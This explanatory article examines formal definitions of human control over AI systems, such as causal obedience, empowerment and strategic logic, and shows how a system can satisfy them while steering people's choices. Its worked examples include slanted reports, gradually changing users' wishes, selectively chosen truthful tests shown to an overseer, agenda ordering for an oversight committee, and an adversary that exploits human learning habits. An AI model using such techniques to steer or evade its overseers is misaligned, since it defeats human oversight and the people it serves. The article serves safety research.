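# Manipulation of human choices and input-based definitions of human control

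## Human control defined by what human inputs do

Human control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, in everyday terms, the ability of people to decide what the system does and to stop it. AI safety researchers have tried to define this mathematically, so that an engineer could test or prove that a particular system leaves people in control. Many of their definitions are input-based, meaning that they count people as being in control if human inputs, such as a shutdown request, an approval or a choice from a menu, have enough power over what happens. However, a capable system can also influence the inputs. It can select the information a person sees, arrange the options, or gradually change what the person wants, and then faithfully carry out the choice it has brought about. Nobody has yet found a formal condition that clearly rules this out, and the attempts draw on causal modelling,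 information theory, logic and the philosophy of autonomy.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the control predicate

The exact wording of a definition of control matters most when someone intends to prove something with it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a research programme with that aim, guaranteed-safe AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious failures. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

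Their alternative has three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainty does not reduce to a single probability. The second is a safety specification, the property that the designers require. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The third is a verifier, a procedure that computes or bounds that number. The system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates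 to disease.

The world model is needed because most properties worth guaranteeing concern outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only check relations between the system's inputs and outputs, which can't express "no human comes to harm" or "people stay in control." Guaranteeing control therefore requires a control predicate, a formal statement about the world model that is true exactly when the humans in it count as being in control.

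Such a predicate can refer only to things the model has variables for, so Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. An engineer needs only two variables, one for the shutdown request and one for whether the system is running, to state that the first determines the second. The engineer would need more to state that the person made the request, or withheld it, without improper influence: variables for what the person believed and wanted and for how the system affected both, and a criterion for "improper".

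People are the hardest part of any such model, and an accurate, interpretable model of their behaviour may be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people as nondeterministic. The model lists a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one of them. This cautious approach is sensible for many purposes, but it does not help much with manipulation. The class may well include the behaviour of a manipulated person, but nothing in the model marks that behaviour as manipulated.

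### Three ways to write the definition

The most direct version of input-based control uses causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation determines one variable's value from the values of its causes. An intervention, written do(H=h), overrides the equation for H and sets H to h. Everything downstream of H then changes accordingly, and everything upstream stays the same.

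Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, apply this to a chatbot that its developers have trained to maximise the time a person spends with it. The chatbot acts first, by shaping the conversation. The person then asks it to stop or lets it continue; this is the human decision node, H, with H=0 standing for a shutdown request. The chatbot responds, and finally it has either shut down or not, which the variable S records. S=0 means that the system and any subagents it has created have stopped. Obedience is the condition

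P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1

or, in words: if someone set the person's input to "shut down", the system would shut down with certainty.

The intervention in this formula does real work. Carey and Everitt also describe a weaker property, on which the system merely never keeps running after a request that actually occurs. A chatbot so charming that nobody ever asks it to stop would have that property trivially. Full obedience also covers the request that never comes. The price is that setting H by hand deletes the equation that normally produces H, and with it every route by which the earlier conversation could have affected the person. Their framework allows that equation to be anything at all, since they do not assume a rational human, and obedience places no constraint on it. (They do not offer obedience alone as a definition of control. Their full definition adds vigilance, the property that the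 human requests shutdown whenever continuing is worse in expectation than stopping, and caution, which requires that shutting down would not itself leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline.)

Information theory supplies a graded measure in place of a yes or no. A channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, possibly with noise, and its capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the sender can get through by choosing inputs well. If the signal is a person's actions and the thing received is a later state of the world, the capacity measures how much difference the person is able to make. Researchers call this quantity empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained artificial assistants to increase it. With w for the current state of the world, A for a sequence of the person's actions and W for the state some fixed number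 of steps later, the definition is

E(w) = max over p(A | w) of I(A; W | w)

Here I is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know which actions the person took. The maximum is over all probability distributions p that the person's actions might follow.

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening all four gains nothing over opening B and C. If the person can also stay put, there are three distinguishable end states, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With every door shut, it is zero. The distribution p is a way to probe what is possible, and as they note, it "never generates the behavior directly". The formula does not include what the person tends to do, so someone whom the robot has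 talked into always using door B has the same empowerment, 1.58 bits, as someone who makes up her own mind.

A third tradition comes from logic. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out alternating-time temporal logic in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2002, as a language for stating what groups of agents can bring about. Its central formula is

⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ

which *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) glosses as the claim that the group A has a collective strategy to enforce the property γ. The property can refer to the next state, to all future states or to some future state, so that "the human can ensure that the system is eventually off" becomes ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ F off, with F for "now or at some time in the future". *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (2023), which applies the logic to systems of human users and AI components, spells out when such a formula is true. There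 must be a strategy for the group such that γ holds on every course of events compatible with it, while the other agents choose freely among the moves open to them. The guarantee is therefore a strong one, in that it holds against the worst the AI system could do within the model.

It is also a guarantee about a strategy that the human may never use. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) gives the formula a stricter reading, in which the group "can identify and execute" the strategy. That is closer to what people ordinarily mean by being in control, but it still doesn't establish whether the group will want to use the strategy.

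Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, present a similar idea without formal logic. They call an AI technology unstoppable to humanity if no group of humans existing at the time could halt or reverse its transformative effects, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that this should be done. The word "suddenly" works much like the intervention in the causal formula, because it assumes the agreement without considering how likely people are to reach it. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this omission by describing a possible path to extinction that humanity could prevent at every point but never does, which they set aside as outside their focus. They also list manipulating nations into ceding control of their resources among the capabilities that could make a system unstoppable.

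Each of the three formulas replaces the person's actual choice with a hypothetical one. The causal formula sets the choice directly, the informational one picks a distribution of actions by maximisation, and the logical one requires only that a suitable strategy exist. All three take the source of the person's actual choice as given. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to "set and get goals", and treats choosing what to do as no less important than being able to do it. In those terms, input-based definitions deal with getting goals and assume that the person has set them.

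### Why designers like these definitions

Leaving out the origin of the choice has large practical advantages, mainly that the designer does not need a theory of human values. A specification that refers to what is good for people is very hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Learning the specification from data is also difficult, because even unlimited data from most sources would not single out one reward function (a numerical score for how good outcomes are). A simple proxy for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a strong optimiser is working against the proxy.

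Their scale of specifications runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want). Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to put in a formal language, and obedience seems to belong near that level. Carey and Everitt call obedience "not value-laden", but both conditions they add to it refer to the human's true utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for that person. This is awkward because a designer who had that function could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need of instructions. Obedience still requires a definition of shutdown, which is not trivial for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other systems.

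Empowerment has the same attraction, and some experimental evidence supports it. Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks in the centre of a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. One assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. When it considered two candidate goals that included the true one, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. When neither candidate was the true goal, the success rate fell to 55%, in part because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. An assistant that simply raised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though more slowly, at 4.8 steps. This result supports the claim that an assistant can help without knowing the goal. However, the simulated person was a simple program that moved greedily towards a fixed goal, so the experiment did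 not test what happens when the assistant can alter the goal.

The other advantage of these definitions is that they can be checked, at least in principle. Obedience is defined by behaviour, and Carey and Everitt argue that behavioural definitions are easier to test than those that refer to a system's intentions, since a tester needs no access to the system's internals and no assumptions about its design. A standard algorithm, Blahut-Arimoto, computes empowerment exactly when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. Larger problems require approximations. In their study with human users, Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of the end states that random actions produce. Computer scientists have also written programs that decide whether a strategic formula holds in a given model, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026)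 cites several such tools and related complexity results.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent that an adversary has modified, whether it will ever stop accepting correction. The paper also shows that an auditor could certify safety over a finite horizon in a reasonable amount of computing time. Its guarantee that the human benefits still assumes that the human is vigilant.

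### Non-manipulation as a separate requirement

It would be unfair to suggest that researchers once took obedience to be sufficient and only later noticed manipulation. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, treated the two as separate from the start. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. A corrigible system must, at a minimum, meet four criteria:

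1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Soares and colleagues explain why the first criterion is not enough without the second. A sufficiently capable agent could avoid being switched off in several ways, including disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, or "psychologically manipulating the programmers into not pressing the button". An agent that manipulated its programmers this way could still be ready to shut down if anyone pressed the button.

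In their mathematical model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The probability of a press depends on the agent's first action, so the agent can affect the human input from the outset. The model does not define manipulation. Soares and colleagues consider actions that require some sacrifice from the agent and make a press less likely, but they immediately add that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a new subagent accepts correction, and thereby convince its programmers that they don't need to press the button. That action fits the description but seems entirely proper.

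The second criterion also became narrower when they turned their informal list into five requirements on a utility function. The function must reward shutdown when someone presses the button. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press and no incentive to cause one. Any agents it leads the system to build must also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise the system should pursue its normal task. Manipulation is now covered only as a way to prevent or cause a press. Nayebi takes his definition of corrigibility from this second list but adds truthfulness as a separate goal. Carey and Everitt compare their own conditions with the original four criteria. They find that obedience covers the first, and also the third and fourth, because the request must actually lead to the shutdown of the system and its subagents. For the second they need vigilance and caution, which they concede still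 allow some forms of manipulation.

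## An example in which the definition holds and the human is steered

A small model shows how a system can meet all of these definitions and still largely decide the outcome. The model is only an illustration with hypothetical numbers, and experiments would be needed to measure how much real messages change people's choices.

### The model and its numbers

Suppose an AI system has spent a month managing a woman's household bills. It has switched some suppliers, cancelled some services and charged fees, and it now asks her whether to stop or continue. Let L be what she wants, given what the system has actually done, with L=0 for stop and L=1 for continue. The two values are equally common among the system's users. H is her choice, and S is whether the system then stops (S=0) or keeps running (S=1). The system always carries out her choice, so S=H.

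The choice can differ from the wish because she knows what she cares about but does not know everything the system did. Before she chooses, the system may send her a report, M. There are three cases:

- With no report, she relies on general impressions, and H matches L with probability 0.6.
- A plain report lists the changes and the fees. H then matches L with probability 0.9.
- A slanted report describes the savings at length and leaves the fees to a linked page. She then continues with probability 0.95, whatever L is.

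The causal diagram is L → H ← M and H → S. The report affects whether the system stops only by affecting her choice.

Among 1,000 such users, 500 want to stop the system. Of these, 450 stop it after the plain report, but only 25 do after the slanted one. The other 500 want to continue, and 475 of them do after the slanted report, compared with 450 after the plain one. A designer who interviewed only these users might therefore prefer the slanted report. Across all 1,000 users, however, the slanted report gives only 500 the outcome they want, fewer than the 600 the system would achieve by sending nothing.

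Mutual information expresses the same loss in bits. The uncertainty of an event with probability p is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). With the plain report, half of all users stop, so the uncertainty about S is 1 bit. Knowing L reduces this to h(0.1), or 0.469 bits, so the mutual information between L and S is 0.531 bits. With the slanted report, the uncertainty about S is h(0.05), or 0.286 bits, and knowing L does not reduce it. The mutual information is therefore zero, which means that what users want has no bearing on what happens.

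| | No report | Plain report | Slanted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who continue | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Outcome matches the wish | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Obedience, P(S=0 \| do(H=0)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity from H to S | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information between L and S | 0.029 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |

Obedience and capacity are the same in every column. The human's strategic ability does not change either, because she can always ensure that the system stops.

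The system's influence can be measured in bits too. If it can also slant a report towards stopping, with equal success, it has two messages, each of which produces the intended outcome with probability 0.95. The capacity of the channel from M to S is then 1 − h(0.05), or 0.714 bits. The user still has the full 1 bit, even though S can take only two values, because capacities are not shares of a fixed total. Her capacity is calculated by holding the report fixed and varying her choice, while the system's is calculated by varying the report and letting her respond as people do. A user capacity of 1 bit out of 1 therefore doesn't mean that nobody else has any influence.

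### Why obedience does not depend on the report

An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, which is very useful for many purposes. For example, *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes using interventions to assess how well a treatment works, by comparing outcomes at different imposed levels of the treatment. Patients who choose a drug may differ from those who refuse it, so a researcher who wants to know what the drug does has to remove the influence of whatever led people to take it.

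Obedience applies the same tool to the shutdown request, and this correctly shows what the request does. But the report influences whether people make the request, and the intervention removes that influence too. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves that replacing a variable's function with a constant removes exactly the arrows that enter that variable. In his worked example, which has the same structure as the path from the report to the outcome, A affects B, B affects C, and C is always twice B. Under do(B=7), C is 14 regardless of A.

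Makhija also proves that an outcome depends only on interventions on its ancestors, meaning the variables from which a chain of actual dependencies leads to it. After do(H=0), the only arrow left in the household model is H → S, so M is no longer an ancestor of S and no report could change the result of the obedience test. Carey and Everitt rely on this in one of their proofs, where they replace the human's behaviour with an arbitrary alternative and show that obedience is unaffected, because the intervention overrides the alternative as well.

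The obedience test detects interference between the request and the shutdown, but not interference before the request. Suppose that the system, besides sending the report, had set up a second program to keep managing the bills after shutdown. That action would affect S by a route that does not go through H. The intervention would leave that route in place, so obedience would fail.

The definition holds with the slanted report because obedience concerns the link from H to S, and that link is perfect in this model. The result does not depend on the do-operator, since the weaker, purely observational condition, that the system stops whenever a user actually asks it to, also holds. The system does stop for the 5% of users who ask. Interventions can still express the difference between the two reports. If we intervene on the report instead of the choice, 95% of users continue under do(M=slanted)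 and 50% under do(M=plain).

Carey and Everitt give their own example with much the same structure. A human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and a system that manipulates her may lead her not to request it when she should. One policy they examine manipulates her and then does what she asks. This policy is obedient but violates the vigilance condition, and it leaves her with an expected utility of −1/4, which does not exceed what she would get from shutdown.

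### Why capacity does not depend on it either

H would send the most information to S if users chose "stop" half the time and "continue" half the time. Because the system copies every choice faithfully, the capacity is 1 bit. After the slanted report, users choose "stop" 5% of the time, but the calculation replaces this figure with 50%.

That substitution is deliberate. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the measure in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, and empowerment is meant to capture this value of being prepared. The person's likely next action does not matter for that purpose.

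Salge and colleagues also see it as a strength that the measure is local, meaning that it can be computed from the agent's immediate dynamics alone. In the household model, these dynamics are the link from H to S, and the report is not part of them.

One might try to repair the measure by using the choices that people actually make. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how the candidate measures relate. They prove the ordering

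information from goal to outcome ≤ information that actual behaviour generates ≤ capacity

With the plain report, the three quantities are 0.531, 1 and 1 bit. With the slanted report, they are 0, 0.286 and 1 bit. The middle quantity falls when the report is slanted, but it is still the wrong thing to measure. If a report were so confusing that users picked at random, their choices would generate the full 1 bit of information about the outcome, even though the outcome would have nothing to do with what they want.

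That leaves the information between L and S, which does separate the plain report from the slanted one. It has two drawbacks as a definition of control. First, it refers to L, and much of the appeal of input-based definitions was that the designer did not need to know what people want. Second, mutual information does not depend on which wish goes with which outcome. If the system worded its question so confusingly that 90% of users chose the opposite of what they wanted, the information would again be 0.531 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that reassigning the outcomes among the goals in any way leaves the information unchanged. In their two-goal example, an interface that delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and an interface that has the two goals swapped, and so never delivers the intended one, both score 0.9 bits. (The score is higher than 0.531 because failures in their example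 lead to a separate outcome, so an observer never mistakes a failure for the other goal.) They conclude that guarantees have to start from how likely people are to attain their goals.

### A winning choice that few people make

The logical definition also holds, because it requires only that a winning strategy exist, and "choose stop, whatever the report says" is one. The formula remains true of the 95% of users who do not follow this strategy after the slanted report.

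The stricter reading, on which she must also be able to identify the strategy, does not exclude the example. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) explains that the strategy must work from every state that the person considers possible, so that she does not depend on "lucky guesses along the way". The user in the example meets this condition because she knows which button stops the system.

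Suppose we change the property and ask whether she can ensure that the outcome matches L. She cannot be certain what L is, because it depends on facts about the system that she may not have. She could match L by guessing luckily, but on the stricter reading she can't ensure a match, because neither button is right in every state she considers possible. The same is true after the plain report, which is honest but still leaves her wrong one time in ten, so the strict condition rules out both the plain report and the slanted one.

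*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) makes a different criticism of this logic, which is that it assumes agents with unlimited powers of reasoning. The paper proposes a variant for human-like agents that accounts for the complexity of a strategy and the resources its actions use. Such a logic might well rule out a system that hid its stop button behind a forty-step procedure. It would help little here, because the winning strategy is to press one button.

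### When the wish changes before the choice

A designer might check choices against wishes directly. Some time after the choice, an auditor could give a sample of users the full facts, ask what they want, and compare their answers with their choices. With the slanted report, the answers would match the choices only half the time, and the auditor would notice.

Now suppose the system works on the wishes first. During the month it gradually makes users feel dependent on it and anxious about handling money themselves. Of the 500 who would have wanted to stop, 450 come to want it to continue, and the others keep the wishes they had. This makes 950 out of 1,000 who want to continue. The system then sends everyone the plain report, and choices match current wishes with probability 0.9, as before. The share who continue is

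0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

or 86%, against 50% when the system sends the plain report and leaves the wishes alone. Of the 500 who originally wanted to stop, only 90 now do so, where 450 would have. Yet the auditor finds that people got what they now want 90% of the time, precisely the figure for the honest system. The report was accurate, the system obeyed every request, and capacity is still 1 bit.

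The information between wish and outcome does not show whether users were steered. Computed from the actual proportions of current wishes, it drops from 0.531 to 0.115 bits, mainly because there is less to learn about users' wishes when nearly all of them want the same thing. It would drop by the same amount if 95% of users wanted to continue because the service was good. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this dependence on the proportions by fixing the probabilities of the goals in advance, equal unless stated otherwise. With equal probabilities, the figure for current wishes is 0.531 bits again and does not reflect the change in wishes.

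Comparing outcomes with the original wishes would expose the change, since the two agree in only 54% of cases. But the comparison would also flag legitimate changes of mind. If the same 450 people had changed their minds because they found over a month that the system saved them time and money, every number in this version would be the same, and few would say that anyone had manipulated them. To distinguish the two cases, the model would need a variable for how the wish changed and a rule for which ways of changing it are acceptable.

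## Steering choices through information and options

In the last version of the household example, the system changed what its users wanted. A system can often get the outcome it favours without changing people's values. It can choose what they learn, arrange their options, or work out how they respond to rewards and time the rewards accordingly. In every case below, the human input still determines what happens next, so obedience holds.

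### Truthful information and a rational listener

Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by changing people's incentives or making an action easier. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that even a careful listener can be persuaded without anyone lying to her.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

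If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best option is an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and also in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent. When the result points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives the judge's new belief:

P(guilty | result) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

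This is just enough for a conviction. The result occurs in 60% of cases, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) avoids the tie by having him point to guilt very slightly less often.)

For 1,000 defendants, the numbers are as follows.

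| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Always reveals the truth | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Prosecutor's best choice | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The judge is right no more often than if she had heard nothing, but her verdict carries 0.28 bits of information about guilt, compared with zero when she acquits everyone. A designer who measured control by the mutual information between the truth and the outcome would therefore record an increase in control.

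An AI system could be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose it writes changes to software, 30% of the changes are sound, and a human overseer approves any change that has at least a 50% chance of being sound. The system chooses which tests to run and truthfully reports every result. If it picks tests that all of the sound changes and 3/7 of the unsound ones pass, the overseer approves 60% of the changes, and half of those are unsound. No change goes into the software without her approval, so the input-based definitions count her as in control.

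Bayes' rule limits the steering. The judge's beliefs must average 0.3 over all possible results, and every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so she cannot convict more than 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of defendants. If she required a probability of 0.9, no investigation could make her convict more than a third. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only restriction rationality imposes. For any distribution of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it.

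They also show that the sender gains whenever the listener would not already do what he wants and would not change her action after a small change in her beliefs. Approval and shutdown decisions often meet both conditions because they offer only two choices. A graded response could remove the gain. If the overseer gave the system a budget proportional to her confidence in its work, the average budget would be the same whatever tests the system picked, because her confidence would still average 0.3.

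Knowing the prosecutor's method does not help the judge, and his strategy depends on her knowing it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* notes that if the prosecutor always claimed guilt, a judge who knew this would ignore the claim and acquit everyone. He does better if he can commit to a particular investigation before he knows the result. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same example to study the value of such a commitment. An AI system with complete, public logs of its tests resembles the prosecutor with the legal duty to report. The logs prevent it from hiding a bad result, which is valuable, but they do not give the overseer a say in which tests it runs.

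The duty to report everything is a strong assumption. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a setup where a language model plays the judge. The prosecutor knows all the evidence and may reveal only some of it, but whatever he reveals is true. The judge's instructions include these rules, so an ideal judge would allow for what the prosecutor might have left out.

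The slanted report in the household example worked only on users who made no such allowance. The report had the same effect whether they wanted to stop or to continue, so a fully rational user who knew the system's policy would have learned nothing from it. Someone who does not know the policy or fails to correct for it has no guarantee like the 60% limit.

To represent this kind of steering, a world model needs a variable for the sender's information policy, which is the rule for what report the person would receive in each possible state of the world. It also needs variables for her beliefs before and after the report. A record of the report alone would not reveal the steering, because the report is true. Checking her beliefs for errors would not reveal it either, because 0.5 is the probability that the evidence supports.

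### The order and selection of options

A system can also steer people who already know everything relevant, if it arranges the options. Suppose that three people oversee an AI system and must decide whether to give it full autonomy, give it partial autonomy or switch it off. They rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Partial | Off |
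| 2 | Partial | Off | Full |
| 3 | Off | Full | Partial |

Members 1 and 3 prefer full to partial autonomy, members 1 and 2 prefer partial autonomy to off, and members 2 and 3 prefer off to full autonomy. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes.

If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, whoever sets the order picks the outcome:

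- Partial against off, then the winner against full: the committee chooses full autonomy.
- Off against full, then the winner against partial: it chooses partial autonomy.
- Full against partial, then the winner against off: it switches the system off.

An AI system that prepared the agenda could therefore obtain full autonomy by making the first vote a choice between partial autonomy and off. The members would still vote honestly, and the committee would count their votes correctly.

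The order of votes still decides the outcome when members think ahead, but the agenda-setter has to use a different order. The first of these agendas would no longer work, because members 2 and 3 would vote for off in the first round to stop full autonomy from winning in the second. An agenda-setter who expected this could save partial autonomy for last. The first vote would then be between off and full autonomy, and members who looked ahead would see that partial autonomy would beat off in the final vote but lose to full autonomy. Their first vote would therefore be a choice between partial and full autonomy, and two of the three prefer full.

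Cycles are unusual, however. Only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of the members' rankings produce one, so the chance of a cycle is about 5.6% if each member is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, independently of the others. In the other combinations, one option beats both of its rivals and wins whatever the order of voting.

An assistant can steer a person's choice by leaving options off the list, even if her preferences contain no cycle. If she has a consistent ranking of four electricity tariffs and the assistant shows her only the third-best and the worst, she will choose the third-best. The assistant can get her to choose any tariff except her least favourite by deciding which two to show.

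Input-based measures capture some of this steering, but not the part that matters most. Empowerment falls when a menu shrinks, from 5.64 bits (log₂ 50) for a choice among 50 tariffs to 1.58 bits for a choice among three. But it is 1.58 bits whichever three tariffs the assistant picks. If the person could find the other 47 on a comparison website, it remains 5.64 bits, even if she never visits the site. Under all three agendas, any two committee members have the strategic ability to enforce any option they agree on, since they have a majority in every vote.

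These definitions omit the menu of options and their order. The model has to treat both as things the system can affect. It must also include the options the system could have offered but didn't, along with people's rankings, which are needed to work out whether a different agenda would have changed the result.

### Exploiting the way people learn

The voters and the judge reason without mistakes. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied steering that works through habits of learning, and tested it on people.

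They first trained a small neural network, the learner model, on records of people playing a simple game, to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward) to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the learner model towards a target. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games. Once the adversary worked on the learner model, they had it play against new human participants recruited online.

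In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, then saw a happy face if the choice was rewarded and a sad face if it was not. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It was meant to make players prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the game, so it could not make the target square better overall. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

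The adversary did this largely through timing. It tended to put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. For simulated players who tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it. The strategy was specific to human habits. Against a standard learning algorithm, the share of target choices was only 55.2%.

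The second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for most of them, but hold back for the 10% that were "no-go" shapes. The 139 people who faced the adversary's sequence made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random sequence. The difference is modest, but the adversary could control only the timing of the no-go shapes and received no information about how the individual player was doing. It placed more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people in the training data were more likely to make mistakes.

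In the third game, which was about trust, a human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues collected training data from 232 people who played with a trustee that repaid at random, and then trained two adversaries to play the trustee. The first was trained to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once they had come to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. The second was trained to equalise the two players' total earnings. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either the random trustee or the first adversary. The same technique can serve a purpose that the participants might well endorse.

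The games were artificial and the stakes tiny. Participants received 40 cents, plus a cent for each happy face in the first game and for each unit earned in the third. The adversary was also less effective on people than on the learner model, which chose the target square 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the training and testing groups differed. They also warn that a learner model may predict badly once an adversary pushes people into situations absent from the training data.

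A world model would need a variable for the person's learning state, meaning a summary of past choices and rewards that predicts the next choice, and an equation for how each new reward changes that state. The learner model had such a variable, and it was small in these experiments because the networks had no more than ten internal units. This somewhat weakens the objection that nobody can model people well enough to verify anything about manipulation. In a simple game, a designer could run the same learner model to check for steering. But those units' values have no obvious meaning, and it is far from clear that a similar approach would work for a conversation.

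### How persuasive current AI systems are

Most people would meet this kind of influence in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well AI systems persuade people in that setting, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with someone who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or an AI system, assigned at random, and participants did not know which they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

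The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world champion debaters. The selected laypeople were the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters voted on which issues to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Attitude shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
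|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 points. The best individual human's estimated effect was four points below the AI average. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

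Volume seems to explain much of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted how far attitudes moved, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell how much of what a persuader said was false. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

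In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI system increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence.

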